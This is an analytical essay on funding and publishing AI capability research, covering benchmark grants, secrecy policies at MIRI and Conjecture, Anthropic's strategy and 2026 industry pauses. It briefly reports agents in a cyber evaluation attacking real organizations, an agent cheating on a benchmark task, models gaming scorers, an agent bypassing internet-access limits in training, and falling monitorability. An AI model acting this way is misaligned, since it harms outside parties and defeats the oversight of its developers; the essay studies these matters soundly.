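Testing strong agents can itself do harm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a cyber evaluation. AISI has disclosed that agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations during one of its routine cyber evaluations. In October 2026, AISI described the changes it had made to secure its tests and the work that remained. A group that can't contain a strong agent has a good reason not to build one, even if it doesn't plan to publish it.

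### Delaying release

A group can also publish its scores at once and keep the scaffold private until ordinary agents do as well without it. This preserves most of the warning while giving other developers little to copy. But outside researchers can't check the result until the scaffold is released, and by then the model it was designed for may be out of date. The group could let another evaluator repeat the test in confidence, though each copy it shares makes a leak more likely.

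How long the group should wait before releasing the scaffold depends on which agents it is worried about. In late 2025, AISI estimated, using outside data, that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. A scaffold that no longer improves agents built on closed models may still improve those built on open models, so the group should also check the latter before release.

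## Safety funders and agent benchmarks

In November 2023, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work since renamed Coefficient Giving, asked researchers to propose benchmarks for language-model agents. It awarded $25 million in grants before closing the call in July 2024. Some of the recipients also built agents, and some of the funded work has since helped to train agents.

### The 2023 call

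*Two New Requests for Proposals* (Cotra, 2023) announced the call by noting that some experts expected AI to outperform professionals at virtually all tasks within decades, while others thought people were exaggerating what language models could do. Open Philanthropy believed that existing benchmarks couldn't settle the disagreement. In WebArena, for example, an agent carries out tasks on working copies of ordinary websites. The tasks are realistic, but even a perfect score wouldn't show whether the agent could do an accountant's job.

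Open Philanthropy wanted tests that would show whether and when agents could replace people in large professions, cause destruction on a large scale, or greatly speed up research, especially AI research. It looked for three qualities:

- Construct validity: a high score should mean that the agent has the real-world ability.
- Consequential tasks: the hardest tasks should take an expert at least a few hours.
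- A continuous scale: scores should rise gradually as agents improve, for instance because the scorer gives partial credit.

A benchmark based on the database move might start with backing up one table and end with moving a busy shop's whole database without losing an order.

In its call for proposals, Open Philanthropy excluded projects whose main aim was a better agent, and gave ReAct and Reflexion as examples of work it wouldn't fund. But every project had to test at least one agent on its tasks, so Open Philanthropy accepted that some grants would incidentally improve agents. Max Nadeau, who worked on the call, told applicants he expected most of the effort to go into measurement.

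Open Philanthropy also admitted that the benchmarks might speed up dangerous AI, but judged that the benefits were greater. The slides for applicants, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, added that researchers could sometimes reduce the risk by not releasing a benchmark.

### Cotra's survey

Before launching the call, Ajeya Cotra checked whether colleagues in the field would want to stop it, because she was worried about the unilateralist's curse. She wrote to 47 relatively senior people who worked full time on catastrophic risks from AI, told them that she expected the work to bring superhuman AI somewhat closer, and asked whether it would still do more good than harm.

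Of the 30 people who replied, 25 were positive or leaned positive, one leaned negative, and four had no idea. Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had been opposed, supporters would have been a narrow majority of the 47.

Respondents were less enthusiastic than these totals suggest. When Cotra asked for their first instinct, only 16 liked the idea and 11 felt torn. In the main question, she also told people to ignore what else she could do with her time, and one supporter thought there was a 50% chance she could do something better.

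Nate Soares was among those with no idea. He doubted that anyone had a plan for responding to dangerous capabilities, and he thought evaluations might miss the real problems and give people a false sense of security. Oliver Habryka leaned positive, but said his answer depended on how much research on leading agents the call would fund or encourage. Spending $5 million to train frontier models on a wide variety of games seemed bad to him, but he thought training runs costing less than $1 million were probably good on balance.

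One critic argued that an independent party should have designed and run the survey. Cotra had a lot of influence over funding in the field, chose the respondents herself, and began her email by saying that she wanted to launch the call. The answers weren't anonymous, so any respondent who hoped for a grant had a reason not to tell her that her plan was harmful. Cotra had tried to include academics, company employees and people from Soares's institute, but that doesn't remove this pressure.

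The survey is therefore reasonable evidence that most senior safety researchers wouldn't have vetoed the call. It is weaker evidence that the call would do good, because the respondents judged a four-page draft without knowing who would get the money or what the recipients would make with it.

### Grants to people who build agents

Open Philanthropy gave $1,045,620 to Princeton University for a software engineering benchmark led by Karthik Narasimhan, whose group had already created SWE-bench and the SWE-agent scaffold. It also gave $547,452 to Carnegie Mellon University for a project led by Graham Neubig to build a benchmark of web-based office work. Neubig had helped found All Hands AI, the company behind OpenDevin, an open-source coding agent now called OpenHands.

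In 2024 a critic complained that these two grants had gone to professors advancing capabilities. A commenter added that the Carnegie Mellon grant seemed to pay for OpenDevin directly.

The public records don't support the most serious version of this complaint. Good Ventures' *Princeton University — Software Engineering LLM Benchmark* dates the Princeton award to May 2024, after SWE-agent was already public. The acknowledgments in *SWE-agent* (2024) credit Oracle and the National Science Foundation and don't mention Open Philanthropy. The Carnegie Mellon grant's stated purpose was a benchmark, not an agent. But a grant for one project can free up a professor's other money and students for another, and no acknowledgment would show that.

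Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who replied to the complaint, thought it could be right to fund good work by someone who also does harmful work. Funders can check a benchmark's quality more easily than usual, and the grant might draw the recipient away from the harmful work, though it might also subsidize that work. He also found "advancing capabilities" too crude a category, since he considered some capability research among the best things people could do and some among the worst.

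He then argued that a new benchmark makes little difference to developers who want a target, since they can usually find another about as good, but adds more for people who want to understand where AI is heading, who have few good sources of information. In the risk calculation for a planning project, his argument implies that k_s, the counterfactual share of the safety gain, is larger than k_c, the counterfactual share of the spillover. He was still mildly skeptical of the grants, because he expected most such projects to produce something underwhelming.

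### What the grants produced

The Carnegie Mellon grant appears to have paid for *TheAgentCompany*, in which Xu, Song and colleagues (2024) thank Open Philanthropy for its support. The benchmark simulates a small software company with its own code repository, shared files, project tracker and chat system. Language models play the employees. The 175 tasks cover software, administration, finance and other office work.

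Twenty people spent about 3,000 hours creating the benchmark's tasks. Xu and colleagues tested existing agents, mainly OpenHands, so most of the work seems to have gone into measurement. The best model completed 30% of the tasks, at about $4 per task. One agent that couldn't find the right colleague in the chat system gave another user that colleague's name. This is useful evidence about how agents cheat, though the researchers had set out to measure economic impact.

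Narasimhan's group produced work closer to agent design. *SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024), which also credits Open Philanthropy, contains 619 software problems that involve images, such as a chart drawn incorrectly on a web page. The best system solved 12.2% of them. For baselines, the researchers extended SWE-agent with tools for building web pages and taking screenshots. They also concluded that giving a model good tools for exploring code works better across programming languages than making it follow a fixed procedure, which is the kind of incidental advice on building agents that the call allowed.

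*SWE-smith* (2025) thanks Open Philanthropy and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It used language models to plant bugs in 128 real software projects, creating 50,000 tasks for training coding agents. A model with 32 billion parameters, trained on successful attempts at these tasks, solved 40.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a record for open models at the time.

The other project grew out of a grant of $739,866 that Open Philanthropy made to the University of California, Berkeley, for a software engineering benchmark. Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *R2E-Gym*, acknowledge this grant. They built more than 8,100 training tasks from the public histories of software projects:

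1. They found a past change that had fixed a bug.
2. They rebuilt the software as it was before the change, together with tests that failed before it and passed after it.
3. They had a language model write a bug report based on the change and the failing tests.

They then collected 3,321 successful attempts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and trained an open model on them. The open model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 7% to 34.4%. With up to 26 attempts at each problem and a trained system to choose among them, it reached 51%.

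So a safety funder's benchmark grants helped pay for material used mainly to improve agents. The critic of the 2024 grants was right about the general danger, though the clearest case is a grant the critic didn't mention.

The harm was probably small. Jain and colleagues' model was well behind the leading commercial agents, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which they list at 62.3%. SWE-smith and R2E-Gym came out in the same month, four months after another group published SWE-Gym, a smaller dataset of the same kind. This suggests that others would have done the work within months, although Neubig was an author of SWE-Gym too. Newer data also soon surpassed these datasets. In *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026), training on SWE-smith gave slightly worse results than training on SWE-Gym, and a newer collection raised a model's score from 22% to 64%.

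Most of the $25 million went to other projects. Open Philanthropy gave $2,937,000 to Stanford and $2,077,350 to New York University for tests of agents' hacking ability. It also gave $1,700,000 to the Center for Open Science for a benchmark of scientific research, and $863,143 to a project led by Arvind Narayanan, who worked on the study of agent reliability, to benchmark AI research.

### Benchmarks as targets and advertising

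A benchmark can speed up development by giving developers a target. With SWE-bench, a company could test two versions of its agent on the same bug reports and keep the better one. In TheAgentCompany, Xu and colleagues found that agents did better on software tasks than on administrative and financial tasks that most people would find easier. They suspect that developers have concentrated on coding partly because of prominent benchmarks such as SWE-bench, and partly because so much code is public. But companies also expected to make money from coding agents, so it is unclear how much of the effort was due to benchmarks.

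Developers also use benchmark scores as advertising. In March 2024 the startup Cognition promoted its coding agent Devin with a score of about 14% on SWE-bench, far above earlier results. OpenDevin began that month as an open-source response to Devin. OpenAI later paid programmers to check the benchmark problems and released the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Developers began quoting their scores on it when they launched new models.

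FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI introduced in November 2024, when leading models solved less than 2% of them. In December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25%, and Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known this. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch should have been more open with its contributors.

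Coefficient Giving's 2025 call for better evaluations, *Capability evaluations are not on track*, mentions OpenAI's access and notes that OpenAI ran the test itself, with much more computing power than earlier tests had used. A company can benefit from such access without training on the problems, by using the scores to choose between training methods. The benchmark also stopped being difficult sooner than its designers might have hoped. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on the hardest tier.

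### Benchmarks as training material

Training by reward has made benchmarks more directly useful to developers than they were in 2023. An agent benchmark consists of tasks, an environment for the agent to act in, and a program that scores the result. Training an agent by reward requires the same three things, but developers use the score to update the model rather than to report its performance.

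*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes this kind of training. The model works on software problems "from benchmarks such as SWE-bench", using OpenHands as its scaffold. In each round, it attempts 16 problems 64 times each, and automatic tests determine the reward for each of the 1,024 attempts. SWE-bench and OpenHands came from the two groups in the disputed grants, although Open Philanthropy didn't fund the creation of either.

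Some features that make a benchmark informative also make it better for training. TheAgentCompany scores an attempt by

score = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × F

where F is 1 if the agent completes the whole task and 0 otherwise. Suppose a database move is worth four points: one each for making a backup, halting orders, copying the records and redirecting the website. An agent that does everything except redirect the website scores 0.375, and one that finishes scores 1. An evaluator can see progress before any agent completes the task. A developer can use the same partial credit to reward a model that never completes it. In a common form of training that compares attempts at the same task, the model learns nothing from 64 attempts that all score zero.

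Public benchmarks aren't ready to use for training, though. *Avalon-M1* (2026) was trained on 147 environments, most of which its developers built themselves. Nearly all the open-source ones had problems, such as incomplete instructions or scoring that the model could cheat, and fixing them took significant work. Developers do want more environments. The technical report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), on a series of open models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, treats tasks with reliable automatic scoring as a requirement for further progress. Xiaomi released a set of its own for others to use.

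This demand has created businesses. In April 2025 Besiroglu and two other researchers from Epoch founded Mechanize, which builds simulated workplaces for training agents and aims to make it possible to automate the whole economy. Open Philanthropy had been a major funder of Epoch, so people it had supported to measure AI progress went on to work on speeding up that progress. Researchers who publish a planning method and then join a company pose the same risk. People who learn to write difficult, automatically scored tasks have a skill that AI companies will pay for. But the founders might have started such a company even if they had never worked at Epoch.

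### Christiano's estimate

In 2023, a few months before the call, Paul Christiano published a guess that the benefits of sharing capability information are five to ten times the harms. This is the only numerical estimate in the debate. He thought that a realistic improvement in people's understanding of AI could reduce the risk of catastrophe by tens of percent. He expected less harm from acceleration, partly because progress had come mainly from scale and efficiency, not from detailed knowledge of models' strengths and weaknesses.

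His estimate explicitly covered tasks and evaluation frameworks as well as scores. He is married to Cotra, as Open Philanthropy disclosed in the call, so his estimate isn't an independent check on her decision.

His argument about scale and efficiency is much weaker in 2026. Developers now improve agents by training them on tasks, so a public set of tasks with a scorer can contribute directly to progress. The benefit may also be smaller than he hoped if nobody acts on the results. The table uses illustrative adjustments to show how both changes would affect his estimate, with the original harm from acceleration set at 1.

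| Case | Benefit | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's lower figure | 5 | 1 | +4 |
| Half the benefit, because few people act on the scores | 2.5 | 1 | +1.5 |
| Three times the cost, because developers train on the tasks | 5 | 3 | +2 |
| Both changes | 2.5 | 3 | −0.5 |
| Both changes, starting from his higher figure | 5 | 3 | +2 |

His estimate leaves a wide margin for error, but not wide enough for every benchmark. A private test of whether agents can break into power stations gives governments important information without giving most developers anything to train on. A public simulation of office work with thousands of automatically scored tasks mainly helps companies that want to automate offices.

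Training on a benchmark also makes it less informative. In February 2026 OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified no longer measured coding ability well. It found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, and that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it audited had tests that rejected correct solutions. By then a higher score could mean either that a model was better at programming or that it remembered the answers.

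### Whether benchmarks changed any decisions

The call was meant to help researchers agree about what was coming, so that policymakers could set matching safety requirements. There is good evidence that governments used some of the benchmarks. Coefficient Giving reports that the British and American AI safety institutes used LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills, and Cybench, a test of hacking, before the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Evaluators have used other tasks from the call privately.

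However, the use of these scores doesn't show that they influenced any decisions. Both companies released their models, and Coefficient Giving doesn't point to any delay, safeguard or law that resulted from the scores. Private discussions may have had effects that outsiders can't see.

SWE-bench came closer to affecting a company's safety rules. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified partly to track models' ability to act autonomously, one of the risk categories in its safety framework at the time. But the score was only one input, and no public account shows that OpenAI held back a release because of it.

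In May 2025, after testing for a specific danger, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. That result implied a particular response, whereas a company or legislator can't work out what to do from a score of 30% on office tasks. So far, the public record supports benchmarks of dangerous abilities more than benchmarks of economically useful ones.

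### What the funder supports now

Open Philanthropy moved in that direction itself in February 2025, when its next call for evaluations asked for tests of abilities directly relevant to global catastrophes, such as hacking, undermining human oversight and automating AI research. It preferred tests of specific dangers to tests of general skills such as coding. It also wanted researchers to keep representative test problems private, and asked for advice on how to avoid turning dangerous abilities into targets for developers. These requests address much of what went wrong with public coding benchmarks, although developers can still use a test of automated AI research to train models to do that research.

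Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, which has closed, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in 2025. *Request for Proposals*, a listing for Coefficient Giving's AI governance program, set a deadline of January 25, 2026, for projects that reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI.

Coefficient Giving has also supported selected capabilities. Its *Request for Proposals* on forecasting and sound reasoning sought projects that use AI to improve human judgment. It stopped taking applications in February 2026, and the funder expected to support fewer projects than it had announced because it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. In June, Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) advertised a global health call offering $10 million to $30 million for research and policy on the effects of advanced AI, but not for developing new AI tools or models.

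Funders can reduce the spillover from benchmarks through the terms of their grants. The 2023 call excluded projects whose main aim was better agents, but Berkeley's benchmark grant still contributed to a training set. A stricter agreement could require recipients to ask before releasing environments in bulk, and to publish only scores and a few sample tasks while keeping the rest for evaluators. It could also require them to record who used the results and what those people did differently, so that the next estimate of a benchmark's benefits doesn't have to start from a guess.

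## What safety organizations have done and published

Research organizations face the same tradeoff as funders when they decide what to work on and whom to tell. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began keeping most of its results private. In 2022 Conjecture published its rules for handling hazardous findings. In 2023 Anthropic argued that safety research needs leading models, and it has since become a major seller of agents. None of the three wrote a separate rule for planning research.

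### MIRI's private research

In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) announced that MIRI would keep new results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. MIRI wanted clearer concepts for thinking about alignment, and new foundations for optimization that people could understand better than today's machine learning. Planning is a form of optimization, so success could also have helped people build planning agents.

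Soares used two examples from mathematics to explain why MIRI couldn't predict this. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers, which makes results more trustworthy but no faster to compute. In his view, MIRI should share alignment results like that as widely as possible. Probability theory can't recognize a cat in a photograph, but it was central to discovering machine learning methods that can. A result about optimization could resemble either example, and Soares thought the ideas that follow from it might take five or ten years to appear.

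Soares also expected secrecy to speed up MIRI's research overall, although it would make recruiting, fundraising and getting outside criticism harder. MIRI's researchers had been shying away from ideas that might advance capabilities, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone agreed not to share anything. The policy therefore encouraged them to do work they would otherwise have avoided.

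MIRI allowed exceptions to its policy of keeping research private. One researcher who joined after MIRI adopted the policy announced that his work would stay public by default. In December 2020, MIRI said that the research it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. It is hard to say whether secrecy prevented any harm, or whether outside critics would have found the research's problems sooner.

### Conjecture's three levels of secrecy

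*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covers only information that could bring AGI closer. It classifies every project as secret, private or public. Named individuals may know about a secret project, and named groups about a private one. A project that could conceivably advance capabilities starts as secret by default.

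Conjecture limits access to secrets even among its own staff because a secret is more likely to leak as more people learn it. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%.

The default in Conjecture's policy would cover a general planner, but the policy's five examples of hazardous information all concern training neural networks faster. One is merely telling outsiders that Conjecture is interested in a published technique. A reader complained that the policy describes a process without explaining how to judge whether an idea is hazardous. Someone with a new way to plan database moves would still have to estimate how much the method would help other agents. The policy assumes that some employees will do hazardous work and covers only whom they may tell about it.

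### Who may decide to publish

When several people can each publish the same finding, whoever is most optimistic about it decides whether it gets published. Bostrom, Sandberg and Thomas Douglas named this problem the unilateralist's curse, and they argue that people in this position should give weight to the group's judgment instead of acting on their own.

At Conjecture, every member of a secret project must agree before it can be made private, and so must Connor Leahy, the company's chief executive and infohazard coordinator. Before the project can be made public, every member must agree again, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must approve. Conjecture hadn't yet chosen the outsiders, but was considering Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and two other alignment researchers. It promised to dismiss anyone who intentionally leaked a secret, including its leaders.

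The other two organizations gave less detail. Soares didn't say who at MIRI would decide on a release. Anthropic has said it weighs releases case by case and has a formal review procedure for difficult ones, but its 2023 statement doesn't describe the procedure or what happens when a researcher objects.

Strict rules also have a drawback. Suppose five people review a planning method, and each has an independent 10% chance of misjudging whether it is harmful or beneficial.

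| Rule for publishing | Chance of publishing a harmful method | Chance of publishing a beneficial method |
|---|---|---|
| Any one reviewer may publish | 41% | over 99.9% |
| A majority must approve | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| Everyone must approve | 0.001% | 59% |

A majority vote prevents most mistaken publications and mistaken rejections, while requiring unanimity blocks two in five beneficial methods. Real reviewers would do worse, because people with similar training tend to make similar mistakes. An organization's rule also doesn't bind other organizations. If ten organizations independently discover the harmful method and each takes a majority vote, the chance that at least one publishes it is about 8%. Some coordination between organizations is therefore useful, as when Cotra surveyed colleagues before launching Open Philanthropy's call for benchmarks.

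### Anthropic's argument for frontier research

Anthropic writes in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that a major reason it exists is to do safety research on frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. It gives four reasons why smaller models aren't enough.

Anthropic thinks many of the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability. The attack on Hugging Face supports this, since the agents of 2023 couldn't have organized it. But researchers can study some problems in small models. Chen, Wen and Kirchner did this, although they used a much stronger model to find the fixes.

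Some safety methods also work only with large models. Anthropic's examples are Constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes and revises its answers according to written principles, and debate between AIs. Christiano's experience with debate is consistent with this. But such a method needs only a model of a certain size, and frontier models keep growing beyond that size. Many methods that needed the largest models of 2023 now run on models that anyone can download.

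Anthropic also wants to know how safety methods and properties change as models grow. This is a stronger reason to have the newest models, because a trend in earlier models can fail to continue in newer ones. OpenAI found this when monitorability fell in GPT-6 Astra.

If large models turn out to be very dangerous, someone has to demonstrate it, and Anthropic expects that doing so will require large models. METR and AISI already do this with other organizations' models, though they depend on the companies for access.

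These premises support giving safety researchers access to leading models, but they don't establish that a company concerned about safety has to build one, let alone sell agents based on it. Anthropic adds that an organization needs experience in quickly applying safety research to real systems. It acknowledges that safety-motivated research could speed up dangerous technology, but says that too much caution would leave careful researchers working with systems "far behind the frontier". A company could stay a few months behind the leader and still do most of the research Anthropic describes.

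In *Anthropic*, his notes on the statement, Matuschak objects that it hardly discusses incentives, although the company, its investors and its staff would all have strong reasons to go faster. He also says it doesn't explain how Anthropic's actions would affect other AI companies.

### Anthropic's agents

Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it generally didn't publish capability research because it didn't want to speed up progress, and that it aimed to be careful about demonstrating new capabilities. It trained the first Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research, and began to release it only after the public state of the art had nearly caught up.

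Anthropic held back less with agents. In October 2024, it announced that Claude was the first frontier model to offer computer use in a public test. Claude could operate a computer by looking at the screen, moving the cursor and typing. In November, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools and data. It released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

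Critics charge that Anthropic has sped up the whole field, and MCP is the most direct evidence for this. OpenAI adopted it in March 2025 and Google soon afterwards, so developers could write one connector to a customer database and use it with any company's agent. MCP doesn't improve an agent's planning, but it lets an agent that plans well act on more systems. The evidence from Anthropic's computer-using agent and Claude Code is weaker. OpenAI released similar products about three and two months later, respectively, which suggests it was already working on both. Claude Code's success may have attracted investment to coding agents, but nobody has shown how much sooner today's agents arrived because of it.

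None of this breaks the letter of the 2023 policy, which was more about research papers than products. But Anthropic had held back the first Claude until it no longer stood out, whereas it advertised computer use as the first of its kind.

Anthropic's practice also moved away from the 2023 statement's preferred training approach. The statement said that process supervision (judging a model's steps instead of its results) might be the most promising path to safe and transparent systems up to and somewhat beyond human ability. This is the closest the statement comes to a position on planning. Since then, the major developers have all turned to reinforcement learning, much of which rewards results.

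Anthropic gave a safety reason for releasing computer use when it did. It thought introducing the ability while its models needed only basic safeguards was better than first adding it to a much more dangerous model. This resembles the overhang argument, and is weaker for the same reason if early success attracts competitors.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) hopes for a "race to the top", in which other companies copy Anthropic's safety practices because job candidates and customers reward them. He describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He thinks this strategy works better when the company using it is in the lead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He admits to many mistakes in handling this tension, but believes Anthropic's record supports the strategy.

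In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic draws its competitors into two races, one toward superintelligence and one toward safety practices he considers woefully inadequate. He notes that Amodei himself says a company can also set an example from second place. Anthropic's case for leading therefore depends less on what its researchers need than on how much influence the lead gives it and whether that influence makes up for the acceleration.

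### Calls for slower progress

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), it warned that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to control the pace of progress across the frontier, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The letter was about automated AI development as a whole and, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes, didn't call for a stop or a pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the obstacle as each company's fear that the others will overtake it if it slows down alone.

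Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September. He wrote that companies must slow the improvement of capabilities, and proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments seek similar agreements with authoritarian ones.

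Anthropic committed to the first step. Amodei proposed only leaving enough time to make models safe and have evaluators confirm that they are, not halting training.

Amodei's main example of the danger was the swarm of agents that attacked Hugging Face, but he proposed slowing capabilities in general rather than just planning. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models couldn't act coherently as agents and researchers could learn little about alignment from them. He thought an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk, which supports Christiano's view that time becomes more valuable as AI improves. But Amodei also reports that progress has been drastically faster since about the summer, which is hard to reconcile with the hope that building agents early would slow progress later.

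According to the newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support for a slowdown, but President Trump rejected it and China's response was hostile. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk thought research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse but do little about agents that build their successors inside the companies.

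### Pauses and the 14-day rule

The pauses were aimed more directly at agents. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it planned to deploy, and a longer hold on its largest planned run, which it restarted on August 28. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) announced that the company had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after an agent got around limits on its internet access during training, OpenAI announced a broader pause on work in which its most capable models use tools (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). Models use tools to act on their plans, so this pause came closer than any of the policies to treating agents as a separate category. OpenAI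 shelved GPT-6.1 Astra but released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

On November 30, Amodei announced further steps. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research to develop later models. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and paused general releases of new frontier models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that the waiting period could get longer.

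The direct effect of 14 days is small. Suppose each new model makes capability research 20% faster than the last one did. Using the old model for another 14 days then costs

14 × 0.2 / 1.2 ≈ 2.3 days

of progress per model. A 90-day wait would cost 15 days. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, reports that Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days of every leading company.

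The post also argues that outsiders can't verify the training delay, because only Anthropic knew the original date and only it will decide when its safeguards are good enough. The post does accept that something was postponed, because Anthropic's stock market filing mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. But Anthropic released three models between the September and November essays, so the earlier call for slower progress hadn't stopped it from selling better agents. Embedded evaluators could check such claims, but Mowshowitz writes that the companies haven't given them the full employee-like access they promised.

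The 14-day rule exempts work on alignment, security and safety, giving that work a short head start with each new model. Agent planning is hard to classify under such a rule. For example, Anthropic could classify a planner that rejects destructive database commands as safety work and immediately use its newest model to build the planner, even if the planner would also help Anthropic's next agent finish longer tasks.
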